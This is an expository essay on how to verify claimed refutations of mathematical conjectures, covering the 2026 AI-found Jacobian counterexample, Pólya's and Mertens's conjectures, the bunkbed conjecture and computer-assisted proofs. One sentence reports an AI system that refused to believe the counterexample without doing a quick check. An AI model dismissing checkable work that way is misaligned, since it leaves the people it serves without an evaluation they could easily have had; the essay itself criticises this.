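We can also doubt our estimate of the doubt, and so on without end. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume observed that mathematicians become more confident in a new proof as they reread it, and more so when friends and then the learned world approve. But he also argued that doubting each judgement in turn would eventually leave no belief at all. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) answers that we aren't rationally required to keep repeating this step. Ord and colleagues calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that the method in their own paper was wrong, the disaster in their example would still have a probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure. Another round of doubt is worth including only if it would change the decision.

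### Which claims to check first

Nobody can check everything, so a researcher with several unchecked claims has to choose which to check. The choice depends on how likely each claim is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much work the check takes.

Without a check, the researcher can either ignore the claim or act on it. The expected loss from ignoring it is the chance that it is right times the harm from missing it. The expected loss from acting on it is the chance that it is wrong times the harm from being misled. A sensible researcher picks the option with the smaller expected loss, and a perfect check would remove that loss. So the rule is to divide the smaller loss by the effort the check takes, and check the claim with the highest result first. The examples below use invented figures, with harm and effort both measured in days of work.

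| Claim | Chance it is right | Loss if wrongly ignored | Loss if wrongly acted on | Cost of check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short formula refutes an assumption in the researcher's next paper | 44% | 60 | 60 | 0.1 | About 260 |
| A 40-page argument refutes the same kind of assumption | 1.5% | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0.09 |
| A 40-page argument shows that a bank's encryption is breakable | 1.5% | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 15 |

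The researcher should check the formula at once. Reading the argument against the paper's assumption would take about eleven times the effort it could save, so the researcher should leave it to someone with more at stake. The encryption claim is no more likely to be right and just as hard to check, but it deserves attention because the possible loss is so large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) states the general principle that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which we should act. It adds that when doing nothing is itself a choice, we have to use rough probabilities if we have no better ones.

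Anyone could move a claim up the queue by exaggerating its consequences. Starting with the easiest checks limits the damage, since many bad claims will fail before they take up a specialist's time.

The order of checks on a single claim also affects the total time. If failing any check is enough to reject the claim, the researcher should divide the time each check takes by its chance of rejecting the claim, and start with the check that has the lowest result. Suppose comparing the statements takes one hour and rejects 40% of claims, while reading the argument takes 100 hours and rejects 90%. Comparing the statements first takes 61 hours on average, because 60% of claims still need the full reading. Reading the argument first takes just over 100 hours.

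A formal statement is often much shorter than its proof. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that OpenAI's ten formal results from August 2026 contained 20.6 megabytes of proofs but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to read. Reading those statements still takes expertise, since they contained 218 definitions written specially for them.

Sharing the results of checks would save everyone work. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. If reviewers there recorded exactly which parts they had checked, the next reader could check a different part.

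### What to build on a claim in the meantime

A researcher can often use an unchecked claim if the work would be easy to undo later. Spending an afternoon exploring its consequences is reasonable even at 44%, and might reveal a contradiction that settles the matter. Proving a theorem that is conditional on the refutation is also safe, because the theorem holds even if the refutation fails. The paper should state the condition in the theorem itself, where later readers will see it.

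For decisions that are harder to undo, the researcher can compare the expected gain with the expected loss. Suppose building on a claim would gain 20 days of work if the claim is right and lose 60 if it is wrong. Building on it is then worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 75% chance of being right. Approval from the one-in-five reviewer would be just enough with the 5% prior, but not with the 3% prior. Abandoning a research programme or replacing an encryption system is much harder to reverse, so it usually calls for a stronger check first, unless waiting is more dangerous.

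Doubts also accumulate when one result depends on several unchecked claims. If a theorem needs five independent claims, each 80% likely to be right, the chance all five are right is only 33%. Researchers who build on machine results should keep a list of the unchecked claims behind each theorem, so they know which theorems to withdraw if a claim is wrong.

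## Verifying an explicit counterexample

A claim that a conjecture is false is easiest to check when it comes with an explicit counterexample, an object written out in full. The reader only has to confirm that the object meets the conjecture's conditions and violates its conclusion. A patient reader can do much of this by hand for the formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026.

### What the Jacobian conjecture says

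A polynomial is an expression made from numbers and variables by adding, subtracting and multiplying, such as 2x − 3x²y. In three dimensions, a polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the space around a point. To calculate it in three dimensions, we find how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs, then combine the nine rates into one number using a standard formula. Where that number isn't zero, the map sends points that are very close together to different places.

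For example, the two-dimensional map (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map (x, y − x²) reverses it. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, some polynomial map reverses it. If such a map sent two points to the same place, the conjecture would be false, because no map could send that place back to both points.

Arno van den Essen's 1997 survey, *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, compares the conjecture to a fact from school calculus. If a smooth curve returns to the same height, it must be level somewhere in between. Similarly, the conjecture is that if a polynomial map sends two points to the same place, its Jacobian determinant must be zero somewhere.

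### The two checks

On 19 July 2026 (20 July in some time zones), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map found with Claude Fable 5. Its three outputs are:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The post stated that the determinant is always −2 and that three different points all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first point is (0, 0, −1/4), the second is (1, −3/2, 13/2), and the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

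The first is easy to check. When x = y = 0, f₁ equals z, which is −1/4, and the other two outputs are 0.

For the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then:

- f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point needs no new arithmetic, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves f₁ unchanged and only flips the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are 0 here.

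The determinant takes longer. At the point (1, 0, 1), for example, the nine rates of change are:

| Output | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| f₂ | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| f₃ | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The standard formula gives 0 × (−7 + 9) − 3 × (−3 + 3) + 1 × (−9 + 7) = −2, as it should, but the claim is about every point. The usual proof keeps x, y and z as symbols, multiplies everything out, and shows that every term except −2 cancels. Cook calls this "a tedious but simple calculus exercise", and computer algebra software does it almost instantly.

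Someone who distrusts the algebra can use plain arithmetic instead. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, counting repeats. The three outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so their rates of change have degrees at most 6, 5 and 3, and the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. If a polynomial of that degree equals −2 at every point of a 15 × 15 × 15 grid, it equals −2 everywhere. So 3,375 exact calculations like the one above would prove the claim.

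Another argument that Alpöge's map has no polynomial inverse does not use the three points, so miscopying them would not affect it. Van den Essen (2026) recounts in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that a former student, Stefan Maubach, noticed that the third output factorises: f₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If a polynomial map reversed Alpöge's, substituting its formulas into f₃ would give a single variable, which is never the product of two non-constant polynomials.

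### Two dimensions remain open

A counterexample in three dimensions gives one in every higher dimension, because the map can leave any extra coordinates unchanged. The conjecture is true in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a linear function, and its inverse is also linear.

The two-dimensional conjecture is still open. According to Monash Lens, computations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100. Van den Essen cites a 1955 theorem of Magnus that proves it whenever one of the two polynomials has prime degree. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (November 2026) takes it as established that counterexamples exist in every dimension from three upwards.

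The refutation also disproves some stronger claims. The 1997 survey proves that the generalised Dixmier conjecture, about algebras of differential operators, implies the Jacobian conjecture in the same number of variables, so the Dixmier conjecture is false for three or more variables.

### What specialists believed beforehand

People easily remember having doubted a claim that turned out to be false, so statements from before July 2026 are the best evidence, better than the answer Cook got from the chatbot.

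In the 1997 survey, van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that the available arguments supported believing it false. The survey gives several related problems with positive answers in low dimensions and negative ones in high dimensions. One was the Markus–Yamabe conjecture, about when a moving system settles down from every starting point. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 1993 and then found polynomial counterexamples in every dimension from three upwards. A year before the survey, Peretz (1996), in *On Counterexamples to Keller's Problem*, had already made possible counterexamples the subject of a journal article. (Keller's problem is another name for the Jacobian conjecture.)

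The 2015 book *Single Digits*, quoted on the Harvard University course web page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture*, describes the conjecture as "widely believed" in two dimensions but "suspected to be false in higher dimensions". In 2017 a mathematics forum user wrote that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could simply write down a counterexample.

Most of the recorded effort did go into proving the conjecture. The survey mentions many false proofs, several of them published, but there were also partial results. Stuart Wang proved the conjecture in 1980 for polynomials of degree at most 2, and others showed soon afterwards that proving it for degree 3 in every dimension would prove it in full. But mathematicians can work on a proof without being confident that one exists, especially when the partial results are interesting in themselves.

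"Consensus" is therefore the wrong word for the three-dimensional case. The surviving statements lean towards the conjecture being false there, but a survey by one specialist and a popular book can't establish what most experts thought. If there was a consensus, it was that the conjecture holds in two dimensions, and Alpöge's map doesn't contradict that.

Reactions after the counterexample appeared carry less weight. In the mailing-list thread *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)* (van Tol, 2026), Victor Miller was "not surprised", because number theory has similar cases in which a property holds near every point but fails overall. Van den Essen was "pleasantly surprised" to receive the formula. His surprise needn't conflict with the survey, since someone can expect a conjecture to fail without expecting a counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post.

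A researcher who gave the conjecture a 50% chance of being false in three dimensions could have taken the announcement seriously from the start. With the likelihood ratio of 15 from the earlier example, the announcement alone would raise that probability to 94%. The blog post *One Tiny Map* (2026) describes an AI system that refused to believe in the counterexample because claimed proofs of famous problems appear constantly. That is a sensible reason to be wary of a long argument, but it doesn't justify skipping a ten-minute check of a few fractions.

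### Confirmation and explanation

Other people had checked the algebra with SymPy and Wolfram Alpha within hours, according to the blog post *Counterexample Machines* (2026). Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that when he woke up in London the next morning, someone had already checked the result in Lean.

The Isabelle proof by Ramos and colleagues, dated 20 July, shows that the nine rates of change are the true derivatives, that the determinant is −2 at every point, and that the three points are distinct but have the same image. Multiplying f₁ by −1/2 makes the determinant exactly 1, so the proof also covers a version of the conjecture that requires that value. AI helped write the proof, but Isabelle checked it.

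Nobody had yet explained why such a map should exist. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

The counterexample looked improbable. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on 21 July, Tao noted that three polynomials of degree 7 could have a Jacobian determinant of degree 18. Every coefficient of that determinant except the constant has to vanish, which Tao counted as 1,299 equations. (The formula in the post, 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 − 1, actually gives 1,329.) Tao compared these with 120 free coefficients, which is the number in one polynomial of degree 7. A map has three such polynomials and so 360 coefficients, but that is still far too few for a random choice to have a realistic chance of satisfying every equation.

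Such a count doesn't show that solutions are impossible. The map (x, y + x⁷, z) satisfies the same equations, and nobody finds it surprising, because its structure makes them hold automatically. The new map also has a structure, which Tao explained by multiplying polynomials. Consider this cubic:

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

We can write the cubic as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which linear factor we split off. These three pairs of factors have the same product, and they correspond to Alpöge's three points. But if we change a pair only slightly, the product still tells us which linear factor we split off, provided the two factors have no root in common. Multiplication therefore gives nearby pairs different products but some distant pairs the same product, as a counterexample must.

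The pairs initially form a space with too many dimensions. Tao imposed two conditions to reduce it to three dimensions, then showed by direct calculation that a polynomial change of coordinates turns the resulting space into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao called this step a "miracle" and had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

In September, van den Essen reached essentially the same map with elementary algebra. The derivation starts from a third output that factorises, x + x²y + x³z, and assumes that the other two outputs contain z only to the first power. Making the simplest choice at each step leaves one unknown, λ, which must satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3. Rescaling the coordinates then gives Alpöge's map. But the idea of starting with a polynomial that factorises came from Alpöge's formula, so the derivation doesn't show that people would soon have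 found the map without that formula.

Someone who already has the formula can check the map without any of this, because one expansion tests all 1,329 equations that a random search would fail to satisfy.

### What can still go wrong

The person checking may have the wrong formula. Suppose someone copies the end of f₁ as y²(1 + xy)² instead of y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy). All three points still go to (−1/4, 0, 0), because y is 0 at the first point and 1 + xy happens to equal 4 + 3xy at the other two. But the determinant at (1, 1, 0) changes from −2 to 664, so the miscopied map is not a counterexample, and checking only the points would not reveal this.

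Software can also misread a correct formula. Mathematica treats "xy" without a space as a single new variable, so pasting in the post's text would give the wrong determinant. The code in *Jacobian conjecture solution* puts a space between the two letters.

Mistakes in the surrounding commentary usually do less harm. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints the map correctly but gives the degree of f₃ as 5 instead of 4. Like Tao's 1,299, this mistake doesn't affect whether the counterexample works. It also wouldn't matter if Alpöge had mistyped Claude's output, because the formula in the post passes the checks.

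A proposed counterexample can pass both calculations and still fail a condition of the conjecture. The map (x², y/(2x)) has determinant 1 wherever it is defined, and it sends both (1, 2) and (−1, −2) to (1, 1). But y/(2x) isn't a polynomial, because it divides by x, so the map doesn't refute the two-dimensional conjecture.

Whether a map meets the condition can also depend on the number system. Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2, which equals 0 in systems where 1 + 1 = 0, so the map fails the condition there. Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, had to modify the map to refute the version of the conjecture for those systems. A researcher can avoid both mistakes by writing out the conjecture in full and checking its conditions one at a time.

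### Exact and interval certificates

Rounding can also make a false equation look true. In a 1998 episode of *The Simpsons*, Homer writes 3987¹² + 4365¹² = 4472¹² on a blackboard. A calculator that shows ten digits gives the same result for both sides, but the equation is false. 3987 and 4365 are both divisible by 3, so the left side is too. The right side isn't, because 4472 isn't divisible by 3.

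An exact certificate avoids the problem by using only whole numbers and fractions. The classic example is a two-sentence paper from 1966 by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin. Leonhard Euler had conjectured in the eighteenth century that a sum of positive fifth powers can equal another fifth power only if it has at least five terms (and similarly for other powers above the second). Lander and Parkin searched by computer and found a sum with four:

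27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

14,348,907 + 4,182,119,424 + 16,105,100,000 + 41,615,795,893 = 61,917,364,224

This is even easier to check than Alpöge's map, because it involves no calculus and the only condition is that the numbers are positive and whole. The equivalent check for maps like Alpöge's is to calculate with fractions throughout. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports doing this for five more maps in three, four and five dimensions.

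Some counterexamples involve numbers such as √2, whose decimals never end. An interval certificate gives a lower and an upper bound for each of these numbers, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value lies between them. Suppose someone conjectures that √2 + √3 is less than π. With two decimal places, the sum lies between 3.14 and 3.16 and π lies between 3.14 and 3.15. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which number is larger. With three decimal places, the sum is at least 1.414 + 1.732 = 3.146 and π is less than 3.142, so the conjecture is false.

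Intervals work well for inequalities, but they usually can't prove that two quantities are exactly equal. An interval might show that a determinant lies between −2.001 and −1.999 without showing that it is −2. One exception is a quantity that must be an integer, because an interval containing only one integer gives its exact value.

A certificate verifies only the claim it was made for. Lander and Parkin also reported that their counterexample is the smallest case of four fifth powers adding up to a fifth power. Checking the sum doesn't confirm that. Someone has to repeat the search or rule out every smaller case another way.

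## Verifying a refutation that rests on a large computation

A patient reader can check Alpöge's map by hand, but some refutations depend on millions or billions of steps that nobody could follow. Anyone who accepts such a result is trusting the program, the hardware that ran it, and the reduction, which is the mathematical argument that a finite calculation settles a claim about infinitely many cases. The best-documented examples predate language models, but a researcher who receives a program and its output from an AI system has the same three things to check.

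### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that a running total, L(x), is never positive when x is 2 or more. L(x) is the sum of the scores of the whole numbers from 1 to x, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and scores −1. The scores for 1 to 10 are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1, so L(10) = 0.

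The numerical evidence was a calculation up to x = 1,500, according to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011). In 1955 Sherman Lehman and W. G. Spohn extended the calculation to 802,000 and found no exception. These tests were misleading because L(x) swings around roughly −0.68√x, and only an unusually large swing brings it above zero.

By then, specialists had a reason to doubt the conjecture. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function largely determine how L(x) behaves. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture would imply exact arithmetical relations among these zeros, and nobody could see why such relations should exist. *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* therefore calls Brian Haselgrove's 1958 disproof of the conjecture "no surprise".

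Haselgrove's reduction also came from Ingham, who had shown that if a certain finite sum built from the zeros is positive at even one point, L(x) is positive for infinitely many x. Haselgrove found a point where the sum equals 0.00495. That point corresponds to an x of about 1.85 × 10³⁶¹, so nobody could calculate L(x) there directly. He did the work on Cambridge's EDSAC 1 computer and repeated it on Manchester's Mark I before publishing, according to MacTutor's *Colin Brian Haselgrove*.

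Since 0.00495 is so close to zero, a small numerical error could have produced it. In *On Liouville's Function*, Lehman (1960) recalculated the zeros and the sum on a computer in Berkeley and got 0.0050. He found another point where the sum is 0.0782, about 16 times as far above zero.

Lehman then searched for an explicit counterexample. Graphs of similar sums rose steeply near x = 905 million, which suggested where to look but proved nothing. Calculating L(x) up to a billion would have taken at least 1,000 hours, so he derived a formula that gave a single value in about 16 minutes. The seventh value he tried, at 906,400,000, was positive. He then factorised the numbers in two nearby intervals and found that L(906,180,359) = +1.

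To check the programs, Lehman compared his table of L(x) with the 1955 calculation, which was done on a different machine. The values matched at all 802 points he compared. Because L(x) is a running total, one wrong score would have shifted every later value by 2, so any errors must have cancelled out before the next comparison. His formula also reproduced values from the table.

Twenty years later, Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, calculated L(x) for every x up to a billion. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, slightly below Lehman's. L(x) is positive for only about 300,000 of the first billion numbers. Both papers also report how often L(x) equals zero in the intervals that Lehman had factorised:

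| Range of x | Zeros of L(x) found by Lehman | Zeros of L(x) found by Tanaka |
|---|---|---|
| 906,180,001 to 906,190,000 | 16 | 16 |
| 906,190,001 to 906,200,000 | 75 | 75 |
| 906,470,001 to 906,480,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 906,480,001 to 906,490,000 | 61 | 61 |

Two faulty programs could easily agree that L(x) is positive somewhere, but they would be very unlikely to agree on all four of these counts.

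### Mertens's conjecture

Franz Mertens's conjecture uses similar scores, except that a number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. M(x) is the total of the scores from 1 up to x. For example, 4, 8 and 9 score 0, so M(10) = −1. Mertens conjectured that M(x) lies between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1.

In 1897 Mertens published a 50-page table of M(x) up to 10,000 and concluded that the conjecture was "very probable", as te Riele recounts in *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture* (1985). Robert von Sterneck extended the table to 5 million and proposed a stronger law, that M(x) stays within half of √x for x above 200. He called this law "extremely probable", but it first fails on the positive side at x = 7,725,030,629, about 1,500 times the limit of his table.

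In 1985, Odlyzko and te Riele's *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* proved the original conjecture false without finding a counterexample. They report that most experts already thought it unlikely to be true, because Ingham's argument about the zeros also applied to it. The result therefore contradicted the pattern in the tables but agreed with the view of most experts.

The tables were misleading because M(x)/√x behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. The waves mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.17. It exceeds 1 only when many waves peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele calculated that 70 of the largest waves would add up to about 1.08 if they all peaked at the same point. Each is close to its peak about a tenth of the time, so all 70 should be close to their peaks at once only about once in 10⁷⁰ tries. The logarithm of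 x would then be around 10⁷⁰, which puts x far beyond any table.

They searched for such a point with a new algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The algorithm wasn't guaranteed to work on this problem. It produced 21 candidates, three of them promising. They then evaluated a sum over the first 2,000 zeros at points near each candidate, having calculated every zero to at least 100 decimal places. The sum was above 1.06 near one candidate and below −1.009 near another.

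This sum is a weighted average of the wave total. If the average height in a class is above 1.8 metres, at least one pupil must be taller than that, even if nobody knows which. Similarly, an average above 1 proves that M(x)/√x is above 1 for some x. Ingham's theorem gives the details, including why this happens for arbitrarily large x.

The search was not guaranteed to succeed, but the refutation depends only on the final sum, which anyone with the candidate and the zeros can recompute. The certificate can be very short. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, reprint one from an earlier paper, a number with 30 digits before the decimal point at which a similar sum equals 1.0034.

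Others have confirmed the result with better algorithms and hardware. *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (Hurst, 2016) uses the same techniques to show that M(x)/√x goes above 1.826 and below −1.837. Kim and Nguyen changed the search method and published their data and code. Their best candidate, which took half a day on a single processor core, shows that the first counterexample is below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight billion billion digits.

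Still, nobody has found an explicit counterexample. Hurst calculated M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶, and *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) describes trying to locate the first one precisely as futile for now. Extrapolating from small cases has also misled people since the refutation. In 2004 Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune used numerical data to estimate that the first counterexample was near e^(5.15 × 10²³), but Kim and Nguyen's upper bound has an exponent about 26,000 times smaller.

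### The bunkbed conjecture

Numerical evidence and most people's intuition both favored the bunkbed conjecture, which turned out to be false. The conjecture concerns a graph with an identical copy directly above it and vertical posts joining some of the points to their twins. A coin flip decides whether to delete each line in the two copies, but all the posts stay. Pieter Kasteleyn conjectured in 1985 that a point on the lower level is always at least as likely to remain connected to another lower point as to that other point's twin on the upper level. In Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked* (2024), the graph theorist Maria Chudnovsky says that "anything our brain tells us suggests the conjecture should be true".

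Igor Pak doubted the bunkbed conjecture because it covered every possible graph. Gladkov, Pak and Zimin first tried to refute it by computer, as they describe in *The bunkbed conjecture is false* (2024). They tested every connected graph with up to eight points, and the conjecture held each time. They then used a neural network to propose graphs with 20 or 30 points.

These graphs had about 100 lines, so the coins could land in about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, ways. The team couldn't check them all, so they simulated 4,000 sets of coin flips for each graph. With that many samples, an estimated probability near one half is typically off by about 0.008. The differences between the two probabilities shrank to less than 0.01, too small to measure reliably, and always favoured the conjecture.

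The team realised that if they found a graph that seemed to break the conjecture, more simulations could make them over 99.99% confident that it did, but never certain. They expected that mathematicians wouldn't accept this as a refutation and that no prestigious journal would consider it rigorous, so they stopped the search. As Pak wrote, "Ph.D. students need jobs in reality, not in theory", and Nikita Gladkov and Aleksandr Zimin were both graduate students.

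A figure like 99.99% also needs care when it comes from a search. If a program tests 100,000 graphs and each has a 0.01% chance of looking like a counterexample by luck, we should expect about ten false alarms. Running new simulations on the candidate alone solves this, and could make the chance of a sampling error as small as anyone likes. That would have been more than enough for a researcher deciding whether to keep trying to prove the conjecture. Mathematicians ask for more from a published result because others will build on it, and simulations also depend on the program being right. Doron Zeilberger told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians will come to accept probabilistic proofs. Noga Alon worried that such proofs might provide less understanding.

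In June 2024 Lawrence Hollom refuted a related conjecture in *The bunkbed conjecture is not robust to generalisation*. His example has ten points on each level and connects them in six groups of three instead of in pairs. A coin flip determines whether each group stays on the lower or the upper level, so there are only 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes, few enough for anyone to check by hand. There is a path to the upper point in 13 of them and to the lower point in 12.

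Gladkov and colleagues replaced each group of three with an ordinary graph of 1,205 points that behaves almost the same way. The resulting graph has 7,222 points and 14,442 lines, and a written proof shows that the upper point keeps its advantage. The two probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁴³³¹. The team also found by computer that a version with 82 points works, with a difference of about 10⁻⁴⁷. The number of simulations needed to detect a difference grows as one over its square. Even the larger difference would take roughly 10⁹⁴ simulations to detect, so the original search could never have found either graph.

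The final refutation doesn't rely on a computer. The team also checked one complicated lemma by computer and published the code. *The bunkbed problem and the random cluster model* (2025) has since used Hollom's example to refute versions of the conjecture for related models.

### Computer proofs that nothing was missed

A search that finds a counterexample gives people something to check, but the final output of a search meant to show that no exception exists may be just "none found", which a broken program could also print. Three well-known results of this kind show how people have come to trust such searches, though none refuted an expert belief.

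In 1976 Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. They then used a program to show that each arrangement is reducible, meaning that any map containing it needs five colours only if some smaller map does. So no smallest map needing five colours can exist, and four colours are always enough.

Appel and Haken had done much of the argument for the list of arrangements by hand, and this needed checking as well as the program. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in it, which they repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found the original proof so hard to verify that they made their own, with 633 arrangements. Gonthier based the formal proof on theirs and completed it in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq, which also checked that the programs worked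 as intended.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that our knowledge of the four-color theorem is empirical because it depends on computers being reliable. Duede and Davey disagree in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, they compare the program to a mathematician's memory, which we also rely on in a long proof without testing it first. Appel and Haken understood every step the program took, and it did only what they could have done themselves, more slowly.

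Duede and Davey don't extend this to neural networks. Even a network that had classified every test graph correctly would give us only the kind of evidence we get from someone's good track record, because we wouldn't know how it reached its answers. They accept a network's proof if a program we understand has checked it. In practice, this means asking an AI system for a program that people can read and run, since its answer alone is much weaker evidence.

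The second result concerns Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges, which fill about 74% of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

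The 99% was the referees' judgement, and nobody had measured how often such judgements are right. Hales wanted more certainty, so in 2003 he began the Flyspeck project to check the whole proof formally. The team finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. During the project they published a list of errors in the original text, but the theorem was true.

The search for a projective plane of order 10 is the most worrying of the three cases. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. Any two points would lie on exactly one line, and any two lines would meet at exactly one point. In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz reported that a search taking about 2,000 hours on a CRAY supercomputer had found none. Lam described the result as experimental rather than a proof in the traditional sense.

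An independent search in 2011 also found no plane. In 2021 Curtis Bright and colleagues translated the problem into logical conditions and used general-purpose solvers to show that no plane could satisfy them all. The solvers produced certificates that other people's programs could check. The work also uncovered inconsistencies in both earlier searches, so two independent programs had agreed on the correct answer even though both had problems.

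### Checking a new result

A researcher who receives a large computation from an AI system should first separate the search from the check of its result. If the search found an object, the researcher needs only the object and a program that checks it. The search code can be badly written or impossible to understand, as long as the check doesn't depend on it. If the search found nothing, the researcher should ask for a certificate that a separate program can check, like those for the projective plane. Without one, someone has to examine or repeat the entire search.

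The next step is to get a second, independently written program, ideally using a different method. Suppose each program has a 5% chance of an error that reverses its answer. If the errors are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both answers are wrong and a 90.25% chance that both are right. When the two agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.25/90.5, or about 0.3%. This chance will be higher if one AI model wrote both programs.

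The programs should report intermediate results as well as their final answers. Two faulty searches can both print "none found", but they will rarely find the same number of partial solutions at every stage. Lehman's and Tanaka's matching counts are much better evidence that Pólya's conjecture is false than the same final answer from two programs would be.

We can also hide known solutions in the search to see whether the program finds them. If we choose 300 at random and it finds them all, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of solutions of that kind, because a program that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of finding all 300. It could still miss solutions of a different kind.

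Hardware errors are usually a smaller concern than programming errors, because a programming error can affect every part of a search in the same way. Lam reported that the CRAY was thought to make about one undetected error per thousand hours, so the search probably contained two or three. Suppose the search had 500,000 equally long parts and a plane would have shown up in only one of them. The chance that one of three random errors fell in that part is 3 in 500,000, or 0.0006%. Running the search again on another machine would reduce the risk further.

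Rerunning the calculation can't reveal a mistake in the reduction, the written argument that connects the calculation to the conjecture, because every program relies on that argument. Once independent programs give the same result, a specialist's time is best spent reading the reduction.

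## Verifying a long written argument

The reduction behind a large computation is a written argument, and some refutations are entirely written arguments. These refutations have no object to test or program to rerun, so someone has to check them by following the reasoning. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture is a useful example because the mathematicians who checked it also described what they did and why people had believed the conjecture.

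### The question and the grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives nearly 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid has more pairs of points at some longer distances. If the spacing is 1, most points in a large grid have eight others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the two steps can go in either order and either direction. They have 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, so n points give nearly 8n pairs at distance 1.

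The number 65 is 5 × 13. Multiplying it by another prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours from 16 to 32. But each extra prime also lengthens the distance, so the grid needs more points to contain it. Erdős's best grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent is always above 1 but slowly falls towards 1 as n grows.

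Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. According to Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Erdős stated this in two forms. The stronger is that the grid formula is the best possible, and the weaker is that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. This refutes both forms. A reader had to check that, because refuting the stronger form alone would have left the weaker one open, and part of the reasoning that OpenAI published is only about the stronger form, including whether that form's wording left a loophole.

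### How fields of growing degree give more unit distances

Terence Tao's post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new, gives a rough calculation that shows why the method works. The calculation starts by writing the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The squared distance of this point from the origin is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi).

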